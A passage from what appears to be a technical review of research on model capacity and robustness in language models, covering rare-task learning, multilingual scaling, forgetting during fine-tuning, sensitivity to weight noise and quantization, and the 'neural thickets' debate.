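This is close to a direct test of brittleness, since the number of examples stayed the same and only their timing changed. Some of the harm from long gaps may instead come from gradient clipping and AdamW. Both limit how far one unusually large gradient can move the weights, so a network probably learns less from 400 examples in a single batch than from 400 spread over many. But both were the same at every width, so forgetting better explains the difference between narrow and wide networks.

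The synthetic tasks satisfy the theory's assumptions exactly, which makes the agreement between the results and the theory less surprising. Real tasks, by contrast, share features, and a language model receives no label identifying the task.

### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained five models with the design of OLMo, a family of open language models, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added examples of two invented tasks in which 100 randomly chosen tokens stand for the numbers 0 to 99, and the model must work out these hidden values from the examples. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a third that indicates whether the first number is smaller than the second. In the other task, the third token stands for the sum of the two numbers modulo 100. Each task has 10,000 possible examples, half for training and half for testing.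 The frequency of task examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies, and they answered training and unseen examples alike correctly. All sizes saw the same amount of data, but larger models used more computation. When Huang and colleagues compared models at equal computation, with one example per batch, the larger ones also reached a lower loss on the comparison task.

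Larger models often learn faster, but the next comparison helps rule that out as the whole explanation. At roughly 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of every size had about the same loss on the added task once they had reached the same loss on ordinary text. With one example per batch, the smaller models followed the larger ones at first, but then their loss on the task stopped falling while their loss on ordinary text continued to improve. Size therefore mainly affected how fast models learned the more frequent tasks, but for rare tasks it also affected what they had learned by the end.

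Models also ended with a higher loss on the comparison task when the examples arrived in larger groups, up to 100 every 100 batches, even though every run averaged one example per batch. Larger models kept more of what they had learned from each group.

### Measurements of gradient interference

To look for gradient interference directly, Huang and colleagues calculated the gradient of the loss on all 10,000 comparison examples and used it as a reference direction. They compared it with the gradient from ordinary text, using only the neurons in an early layer that were most important for the task. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the model with 20 million parameters and almost exactly zero (0.00008 ± 0.02) in the model with 1 billion. When a batch contained comparison examples, the similarity between its full gradient and the reference direction was 0.08 ± 0.02 in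 the larger model, about the same as for ordinary text in the smaller one.

These figures show that ordinary text disturbed the task's neurons less predictably in the small model, but they are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism than they appear. A positive similarity means that an update for ordinary text would also slightly help the comparison task. Updates that undo learning have a negative similarity, as when two tasks pull a weight in opposite directions. The large variation between batches, which Huang and colleagues attribute to random collisions, is presumably what harms the small model.

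Chance similarity between neurons is smaller in any larger model, because the typical similarity between two random lists of numbers is inversely proportional to the square root of their length. Each neuron in this layer receives 192 inputs in the smaller model and 2,048 in the larger one. If the comparison used the same number of neurons in both models, chance similarity would be about 3.3 times smaller in the larger model. The measured variation was about 4.5 times smaller, so the increase in inputs per neuron could account for most of the change.

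This would still be a benefit of spare capacity, since updates for different tasks interfere less when they share fewer directions. But the theory's explanation is different: the common tasks' gradients become weak once the network has learned those tasks. Similarity does not depend on a gradient's length, so it cannot test that explanation. AdamW complicates the explanation further because it enlarges gradients that are consistently small.

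The experiments support the claim that spare capacity protects rare tasks from common ones. They do not test whether larger models have more alternative solutions, because Huang and colleagues did not block one way of learning a task and check whether the model found another. Huang and colleagues say their account complements explanations based on what a model can represent and how efficiently it learns from data. They also suggest that adding more examples of a task may be cheaper than training a larger model, as in the example where 6% of the data had the same effect as a fifth neuron.

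The results may also not carry over to Xu's two-task and three-task arithmetic, where the tasks were equally frequent and their gradients often pointed in similar directions. Utility could still differ between those tasks if one of them needed many weak features, but no one has measured this.

### Sudden thresholds in what a model learns

Under the utility rule, features enter one at a time as a network grows, but if many facts have the same utility, they should all enter at about the same point. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report a sudden change of this kind in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed web text with short biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and counted how many of these facts a model could recall.

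A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the 320,000 biographies in its training data when they made up 25% of the data or less. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when their share exceeded 30%. A model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies to learn recalled almost none of the facts at 30% but 80% of them at 40%. Varying the model's size while keeping the data mixture fixed produced similar jumps.

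Longer training barely helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model on 512 billion tokens, with biographies at 20% of the data. It saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero. They explain this as a knapsack problem, in which each unit of the model's limited capacity goes to whichever data reduces the total loss the most, and below the threshold that is always the web text.

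Their account also predicts that a model can learn more facts when its training data contains fewer of them. If a developer discards half of the biographies at random but keeps the share of the data made up of biographies the same, each remaining fact appears twice as often and becomes more worthwhile to store. In their tests, this increased the number of biographies that the models memorized. Jumps also appeared when they replaced the biographies with problems about the slope of a line, so the jumps are not limited to memorized facts.

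Near the threshold, a small change in a model's data or size can determine whether it learns hundreds of thousands of facts or almost none. The model is brittle in that sense, but the experiments did not test whether it is also more sensitive to gradient noise.

### Adding languages

Languages are a more realistic kind of task load. When a model of fixed size trains on more of them, its performance in each often declines, an effect that researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured it in models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters and up to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text from each. Their formula for the loss in one language is

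L = L∞ + A × K^0.11/N^α + B × K^−0.04/D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in that language. Quadrupling the number of languages raises the middle term by about 16%, because the languages compete for parameters. It also lowers the last term by about 5%, because text in one language helps a model learn others.

The formula shows how much larger a model and its dataset must become if the loss in each language is to stay the same:

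| Languages | Parameters | Tokens per language | Total tokens | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as many | × 1.4 | × 0.68 | × 2.7 | × 3.8 |
| 16 times as many | × 2.0 | × 0.47 | × 7.5 | × 14.7 |

If languages had nothing in common, a model would need about four times the parameters to handle four times as many languages. The actual increase is far smaller, so most of what a model learns for one language must also be useful for others. The penalty also shrinks as models grow, because N is in the denominator of the middle term. By the figures in the table, ten times as many parameters would reduce the penalty to roughly a third.

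How much one language helps another depends on the pair. Longpre and colleagues scored pairs of languages by how quickly a model learned one when the other made up half of its data. A score of zero means the second language neither helped nor hurt. Pairs with the same writing system averaged −0.23, and other pairs averaged −0.39. The effect was often one-sided, so a language that helped another did not necessarily benefit in return.

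*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) reports a more tightly controlled experiment, in models that read text as images. Data and computation per language stayed fixed, so adding languages did not reduce a model's exposure to the earlier ones. Performance on the four original languages still fell on all five tests. A larger model trained on all the languages did better on every test than a smaller model trained on only the original four. Extra capacity can therefore make up for the loss, but a larger model would probably have done better with four languages too, so this comparison does not show how much of the penalty remained. Contrary to Longpre and colleagues' results, new languages with a familiar script did about as much harm as those with new scripts.

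Data alone may not compensate for a lack of capacity. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studies a model of fixed size that rewrites informal text in standard spelling. With 12 languages, performance fell by about 40% even though each new language brought its own data, and by about 52% when the total amount of data stayed the same. The experiment could not separate the effects of capacity, training exposure and interference between languages, so the paper treats them as one combined effect.

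Other experiments found almost no penalty. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them in English, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When each language's share was proportional to the amount of text available in it, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When they gave rare languages a larger share, the loss on English rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. They conclude that limited capacity and low-quality data cause the decline, rather than the number of languages by itself.

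The utility rule can reconcile this with the other results. A language with very little text has features of low utility, which cannot displace those of English. Adding hundreds of such languages therefore barely reduces performance in English, but the model may learn little about them. In the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, every language had an equal share of the text, so each new language's features could more easily displace existing ones. The number of tasks is a poor measure of task load unless their frequencies are also known.

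A theorem suggests that adding tasks could in principle require very little extra capacity. In *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) consider the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words or sentences. Each list can have one part for the meaning, which is the same in every language, and another that identifies the language. The second part only has to keep the languages distinguishable, which takes few dimensions because the number of well-separated directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They prove that 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages. By contrast, in the model that Huang and colleagues analyzed, 7,000 tasks with no shared features would need at least 7,000 neurons.

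The theorem is about the dimensions of the representation, not the weights that produce it. A model must still store which word in each language goes with each meaning, and the number of these pairings grows in proportion to the number of languages. Bafna and colleagues also assume that all languages express the same set of meanings. When they trained small models on up to 100 languages under eight combinations of conditions, representation quality declined on every measure in four of them. In the other four, the languages they tested generally kept a lot of training data.

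### Forgetting after training on a new task

Tasks can also arrive one after another, as when a developer trains a finished language model on a new language or subject. If the model has no room left, it should be able to learn the new material only by overwriting the old. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho et al., 2026) tested this with two small models trained mainly on English and then on Spanish. One had trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The other had 6 million parameters and had trained on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, the capacity the paper cites, this second model could store at most about 3 megabytes.

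During the Spanish training, they penalized changes in the model's predictions on text it had generated beforehand. This technique, called replay, helps the model retain what it learned earlier without the original data. With replay, the lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the heavily trained model could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other.

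They then varied the strength of the penalty for models of several sizes and training lengths. With a weak penalty, every model reached a target loss on Spanish but forgot severely. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models forgot less but could not reach the target. Among models that had reached the same loss in their original training, larger ones forgot less.

Larger models need fewer tokens to reach the same loss, so the larger models in this comparison had both more parameters and less previous training. Either difference could have left them with more spare capacity. Longer training may also make a model's weights more sensitive to any change, even when the model has room for new information. Marek and colleagues acknowledge that they used size and loss as stand-ins for capacity and did not measure how much information the models had stored. Most of their models had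 no more than 46 million parameters.

Replay reduced forgetting much more than extra parameters did. In one experiment, a model with 2 million parameters learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000, one after another. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one, but with replay it retained all four. The network evidently had enough parameters for all four tasks, so its earlier failures came from the training method. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting but slowed training.

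The effect of size is less clear in the larger models that people use. *CapTrack* (2026) measures what language models forget during post-training, the additional training that adapts a model for its users. It found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most abilities, although smaller models did forget more about handling citations. The analysis combined models from different families, whose designs and earlier training also differed, and this could hide a moderate benefit of size. A benefit as large and regular as the one in the synthetic tasks would probably still have been visible. *CapTrack* concludes that the training objective, the data and the ability in question matter more than the number of parameters.

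## Adding random noise to the weights of pretrained language models

In experiments by Marek and colleagues, a small model trained on a huge amount of text could not improve in Spanish without getting worse in English. If it had run out of spare capacity, changes to its weights that teach it nothing, such as random noise, should also do more harm to it than to a model trained on less text. Springer, Goyal and colleagues tested this idea in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). They gave models of the same size different amounts of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, and then added noise to the finished weights.

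### Sensitivity grows with pretraining

The noisy weights are

θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ).

Here θ is the pretrained weights, ε is Gaussian noise, Σ holds the variances of the weights at random initialization, and γ sets the strength of the noise. If a layer's weights were initialized with a standard deviation of 0.02 and γ is 0.1, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 0.002.

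The models had 15 million to 90 million parameters and trained on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text. Each completed a full schedule in which the learning rate fell to zero, so the models with less training were not snapshots from longer runs. Springer and colleagues then measured how much the noise raised each model's perplexity on web text.

Springer and colleagues found that the damage from noise of a given strength grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens, which they call progressive sensitivity. The perplexity of the noisy models first fell, because the intact models kept improving, and then rose as the damage outgrew the improvement. Suppose that repeatedly doubling the data lowers a model's perplexity from 50 to 40, 34 and 31, while the perplexity added by noise grows from 1 to 3, 7 and 14. The noisy model's perplexity is then 51, 43, 41 and 45, so the last doubling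 makes it worse. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. With stronger noise, perplexity began to rise after fewer tokens.

Fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on a particular task, had a similar effect when every model used the same learning rate. Choosing the best learning rate for each task removed the problem for some tasks. For others, including school-level word problems and Python code, more pretraining still eventually worsened perplexity on web text after fine-tuning.

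Springer and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters. They fine-tuned snapshots of the model from different points in pretraining so that it would follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the snapshot taken at 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one taken at 2.3 trillion on a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on science questions. It performed about as well as the one taken at 1.5 trillion, although it had been the best of the three before fine-tuning.

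OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be more robust, but these had also trained on less data for their size. They had trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500. A 7-billion-parameter model would need 17.5 trillion tokens to reach that ratio. The OLMo-1B snapshots also came from different points in a single schedule, so they differed in learning rate as well as number of tokens.

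### Why learning more can let in more noise

To explain progressive sensitivity, Springer and colleagues analyze a network that multiplies its input by two matrices in turn, with no activation function in between. Its task has d features of different strengths, where d is also the network's width. When trained from small initial weights, the network learns the features one at a time, strongest first.

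Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s². But the network now has larger weights in both matrices, and each matrix multiplies any noise in the other. If every weight receives independent noise of variance γ², the expected loss of the noisy network changes by at least

(2dγ² − s) × s.

With a width of 100 and γ = 0.05, the term 2dγ² equals 0.5. If the change equals this lower limit, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the noisy network's loss by 3, and learning one of strength 1 lowers it by 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.4 raises the loss by 0.04, because the added noise increases the loss more than the feature reduces it. Training long enough to learn features this weak still improves the intact network but makes the noisy one worse.

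This supports the idea that noise can do more damage to a network that has learned more features, but it doesn't mean that learning a new feature makes the earlier ones more fragile. Each feature lets in noise in proportion to its own strength, whatever else the network has learned. The network learns weak features last, and they provide the least benefit to offset the harm from this noise.

Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning on a task that uses the same features at different strengths. Fine-tuning moves each learned feature from its old strength to the new one and leaves unlearned features at zero. Each additional feature learned in pretraining is therefore one more that fine-tuning overwrites. A penalty on large changes delays the harm but also limits how well the network learns the new task. The analysis treats pretraining only as the gradual addition of features,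 so it leaves out the learning-rate schedule.

### Rounding weights to fewer bits

Developers often change the weights of trained models through quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few values to save memory. With 4 bits there are 16 possible values. If the weights in a group lie between −0.75 and 0.75, evenly spaced values are 0.1 apart, so rounding moves a weight by at most 0.05. With 3 bits, the 8 possible values are about 0.21 apart. Near a minimum, the increase in loss is roughly proportional to the square of the change in the weights, so going from 4 bits to 3 would make it about 4.6 times as large. Practical methods do better than simple rounding because they choose the rounded weights to keep each layer's output close to the original.

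*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) reports that, at every model size tested, rounding the weights did more damage to models trained on more data. Larger models lost less than smaller ones trained on the same amount of data. Beyond some amount of data, further pretraining would therefore make the rounded model worse, as in the experiments with noise. The paper suggests that a model trained on more data packs more information into its weights, so the same disturbance destroys more of it. This agrees with the claim that extra parameters protect a model and that learning more reduces this protection.

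### The number of tokens or the learning rate

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that the learning rate explains much of this pattern. Under the common cosine schedule, the learning rate falls gradually throughout training, so snapshots trained on more tokens also have lower learning rates. The warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps the learning rate constant for most of training and then lowers it quickly, which lets researchers separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of the number of tokens.

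SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, was trained on this second schedule. Its error from 4-bit rounding rose early on, then stayed roughly level until about 10 trillion tokens. When the learning rate began to fall, the error rose sharply. By 10 trillion tokens the model had seen about 3,300 tokens per parameter, a higher ratio than the one at which OLMo-1B began to decline. A high ratio of data to parameters was therefore not enough on its own to make the model increasingly sensitive.

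Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained a model with 160 million parameters and lowered the learning rate at several points between 12 billion and 100 billion tokens, producing a finished version each time. These versions had similar rounding errors even though they were trained on very different amounts of data. They also repeated the experiments from *Scaling Laws for Precision* with both schedules. Under the cosine schedule, rounding errors again grew with the amount of data. Under the other schedule, they grew more slowly in a model with 70 million parameters and not at all in one with 160 million. The remaining growth in the smaller model could still be partly due to its limited capacity.

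A high learning rate can keep training out of sharp minima. If the loss has curvature λ around a minimum, a step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 50, this factor is −4, so the weights jump to the other side of the minimum and end up four times as far away. With a learning rate of 0.01, the factor is 0.5, so each step halves the distance. In general, the weights settle only if the curvature is below 2/η. This exact limit does not apply to language models, which are trained with small batches and optimizers that rescale the gradient, but they seem to behave similarly.

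In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) estimated the sharpness of five language models at different stages of pretraining by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much each model's next-token predictions changed. In SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus, sensitivity to the noise was flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the learning rate fell. From exactly that point in pretraining, SmolLM3 also forgot much more when fine-tuned.

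The developers of these models decided when to lower the learning rate, so the timing suggests that the decrease caused the change. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues come closer to showing a cause, at least for rounding, because they experimentally varied when the decrease began.

The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps during fine-tuning, also affects how much a model forgets. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters each, using several learning rates for each. Among versions of the same model with equal training loss on the new material, those trained at higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities. A lack of capacity cannot explain this difference, because the versions had the same number of parameters and the same pretraining.

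### Reducing sensitivity without adding parameters

If sharpness causes the problem, training that favors flatter minima should reduce it. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this with a team that included Springer. They start from an approximation for the harm done by a small change Δ to the weights of a well-trained model:

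increase in loss ≈ ½ × (length of Δ)² × (curvature in the direction of Δ).

Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization to reduce the curvature. At each step, this method moves the weights a short distance in a direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favors weights whose neighbors also have a low loss, but it roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

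Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens each, with and without sharpness-aware training, and then fine-tuned them on computer code. At the same final loss on code, fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 in the ordinary model but only 0.1 in the sharpness-aware one. The advantage remained when they compared models with equal pretraining loss, so it wasn't simply because the sharpness-aware model had learned less in pretraining.

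Lowering the learning rate over the last 5% of training reduced forgetting more than lowering it over the last 20%, although 20% gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning. Applying sharpness-aware training to a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model for only the last 50 billion of more than 4 trillion tokens reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics. It also reduced the damage from 4-bit rounding by 40%.

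These results are still partly consistent with Springer and colleagues' explanation. Loss falls quickly when the learning rate decreases, perhaps because smaller steps let the model learn weak features that larger steps had blurred. Those features would make it more sensitive. But a model can learn about as much without becoming equally fragile. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that a higher peak learning rate could give nearly the same loss with less damage from rounding. Averaging the weights from several points in the constant phase gave slightly worse models before rounding than lowering the learning rate did, but better ones after rounding to 3 bits.

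The amount of text may still have its own effect. In the experiments by Watts and colleagues, models with ordinary training became more sensitive as the number of tokens increased. However, these models were trained with a cosine schedule, so longer runs also spent more tokens at low learning rates. The last fifth of training covers 0.8 billion tokens in a 4-billion-token run and about 38 billion in a 192-billion-token run. The controlled experiments by Springer and colleagues have the same problem, even though all their models finished at a learning rate of zero. The learning-rate schedule seems to be the more important cause in the large models, while the evidence for an effect of limited capacity comes mostly from small ones.

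### How often noise improves a model

Adding random noise to a pretrained model's weights sometimes makes the model better at a task. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) found that this happens more often in larger models. They propose that the weights of a large pretrained model lie in a "thicket" of other weight settings, each better than the original at some task. If so, larger models would have more redundancy in the form of alternative solutions.

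They define solution density as the probability that a noisy copy of a model beats the original by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here s is the score on a task, and each weight receives independent noise with standard deviation σ. If 30 of 500 noisy copies score at least 5 points higher than the original, the density at a margin of 5 points is 6%. With a margin of zero, copies that only match the original's score also count.

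Gan and Isola added noise of 0.001 to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. On the GSM8K word problems, the share of noisy copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% in the smallest model to 64% in the largest. On Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share that beat the original by a given margin also rose with model size.

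The copies that improved most on one task tended to do worse on others, and this specialization was stronger in larger models. Most of these copies are therefore not alternative solutions for everything the original model does.

To exploit the improvements, Gan and Isola made 5,000 noisy copies of a model and tested each on 200 examples. They kept the best 50 and took a vote among their answers to each new problem. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM8K from 79.8% to 87.1% and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6%. Across many tasks, the method did about as well as standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation.

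Some of the improvement was only in formatting. In a stricter analysis of Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points came from problems it had failed to solve.

A small experiment suggests that a thicket depends on varied training as well as size. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves such as straight lines, sine waves and square waves. After the network had trained on all the types, adding noise to its weights produced varied continuations, some of which fit a particular line better than the original prediction. A network trained only on lines already predicted them almost perfectly, and noise could not improve it. An untrained network of the same kind had no good solutions nearby.

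### Whether the same noise is comparable across model sizes

Very weak noise would produce a density of around half in a model of any size, so the rise from 0% to 64% does not necessarily mean that good solutions went from absent to abundant. In these tests the models chose each word at random according to their predicted probabilities, so their expected score changes smoothly with the weights. If a tiny change raises the expected score, the opposite change lowers it by about the same amount, and random noise is equally likely to produce either. The smallest model's density of 0% means that noise of 0.001 was strong enough to harm nearly every copy. Weaker noise would probably bring its density closer to half.

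At a margin of zero, the comparison therefore mainly measures how much noise each model can tolerate, which makes it less informative about hidden experts but more relevant to the claim that extra parameters provide robustness. Positive margins are better evidence of real improvements, although copies can still reach them by chance. On a 200-question test, the score of a model with 80% true accuracy can typically vary by up to about 3 points between runs. Luck alone could put a few percent of the copies 5 points above that accuracy.

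It is hard to tell whether noise of 0.001 is equally severe for each model. The largest model has 64 times as many weights as the smallest, so its noise vector is eight times as long, about 179 compared with 22. In the earlier single-layer linear model, noise of a fixed size per weight does the same total harm however large the model is. But in the two-matrix network that Springer and colleagues analyzed, the harm associated with each learned feature grows in proportion to the network's width.

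The noise can also add up within each neuron. If inputs have a typical size of 1, the error is about 0.03 for a neuron with 1,000 inputs and about 0.07 for one with 5,000. By these measures, the same σ disturbed the larger models more, so the results may understate their tolerance. But the noise could be relatively mild if their trained weights or internal signals are larger. Springer and colleagues partly avoided this problem by scaling the noise to each model's starting weights. Gan and Isola do not report density at matched relative noise.

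The models may also have been trained on different amounts of text relative to their size. If all of them were trained on the same amount, the smallest had 64 times as many tokens per parameter as the largest. Differences in the learning-rate schedule could also have affected their sharpness. On Countdown, the smallest model solved only about 0.1% of the problems even without noise, so its density there depends on a handful of correct answers.

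### Matching the gains without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the large gains from noisy copies but questioned the explanation. Adding noise to only one layer of OLMo-3-7B recovered much of the improvement on Countdown. Even adding noise to a single component of the first layer recovered at least 85% of the improvement.

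They then left all the weights unchanged and added noise only to the model's output scores. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Each altered version of the model uses

ℓᵢ = ℓ + σεᵢ,

where ℓ is the list of original scores and εᵢ is a random list with one number per token. Suppose the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 50% and 40%. Adding 0.5 to the second token's score multiplies its relative probability by about 1.65, which is enough to put it first. The model then continues from a different word and may solve the problem in a different way.

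Each version keeps the same random list for every word and every problem, so it has lasting preferences that the researchers can test. As before, they selected the best 50 versions on 200 examples and let them vote. The table shows the results for OLMo-3-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

| Method | Longer answers, 1,000 versions | Longer answers, 5,000 versions | Original settings, 5,000 versions |
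|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model, one answer | 63.3% | 63.3% | 51.0% |
| Noise in all the weights | 74.7% | 80.7% | 70.0% |
| Noise in the output scores | 81.3% | not stated | 72.7% |
| Unchanged model, vote over 50 random answers | 77.7% | 77.7% | 67.3% |

With 1,000 versions to choose from, adding noise to the output scores solved about 20 more of the 300 test problems than adding noise to the weights, a difference of 6.6 points. Most of that gap disappeared when the number of weight-noise versions was raised to 5,000. In the matched comparison under the original settings, the difference was 2.7 points and barely distinguishable from chance. The evidence suggests that changing the output scores works about as well as changing the weights, but not that it is generally much better.

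Across 28 combinations of model and task in this matched comparison, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22. Noise in the output scores was better in three and worse in three, and it was never significantly worse on a reasoning task. The results on Countdown help to separate the contributions of voting and selection:

| Model | Unchanged | Noise in the weights | Noise in the output scores | Vote over random answers |
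|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.3% | 12.6% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.7% | 53.5% | 57.1% | 56.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

For the two larger models, generating varied answers and taking a vote matched or beat adding noise to the weights. For the smaller models, choosing versions that did well on the 200 examples clearly helped. Both results could occur even if the original weights were not surrounded by experts with new skills.

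Dufour and colleagues also argue that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the output scores. At a noise level of 0.001, a linear approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases in which noise changed the model's most likely next token. However, the approximated shift depends on the text the model is reading, whereas their output noise is the same for every text, so the approximation does not show that the two kinds of noise are equivalent. The similar test results are stronger evidence of equivalence.

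A fixed shift in the output scores can be seen as a change to the model, since it is equivalent to giving the last layer one extra list of parameters. The shift's success is therefore compatible with many useful parameter settings existing near the original. Dufour and colleagues say they do not rule out useful structure near the weights and claim only that the gains do not depend on it.

### What remains of the density claim

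They did not measure how solution density changes with model size, and their language experiments stopped at 7 billion parameters. Their work therefore does not test the rise in density that Gan and Isola found between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Among noisy copies of OLMo-3-7B tested on Countdown, the best gained 11 points on the examples used to select it but only 2.4 points on new ones, so most of its apparent improvement was luck. On 200 new problems, copies from the best 50 averaged 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for randomly chosen copies and 67.7% for the original model. The noise directions of the best copies were also no more similar to each other than random directions are.

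Random copies solved only about three more problems out of 200 than the original, which fits the claim that noise often improves a large model. But if randomly chosen copies do almost as well as the selected ones, most nearby weight settings seem to be similar, mild improvements on the original rather than distinct experts.

A test on images gave even less support for the idea of nearby experts. Dufour and colleagues added noise to an image model with 6.7 billion parameters and trained a new classifier on the output of each noisy copy. Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images rose by at most 1 point, whereas adding noise to the classifier's output scores raised it by 5 to 6 points. Much of that gain came from correcting how often the classifier chose each category.

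Gan and Isola do not appear to have published a reply, although Dufour and colleagues thank Isola for feedback on their paper. Measuring density at several noise levels in each model would help settle the remaining question, especially if the models had the same training schedule and number of tokens per parameter. If small and large models reached the same density once the noise was scaled to their weights, the original result would mostly reflect the choice of noise. If large models still had more noisy copies that clearly beat the unperturbed model on new problems, that would be evidence that extra parameters bring more alternative solutions.
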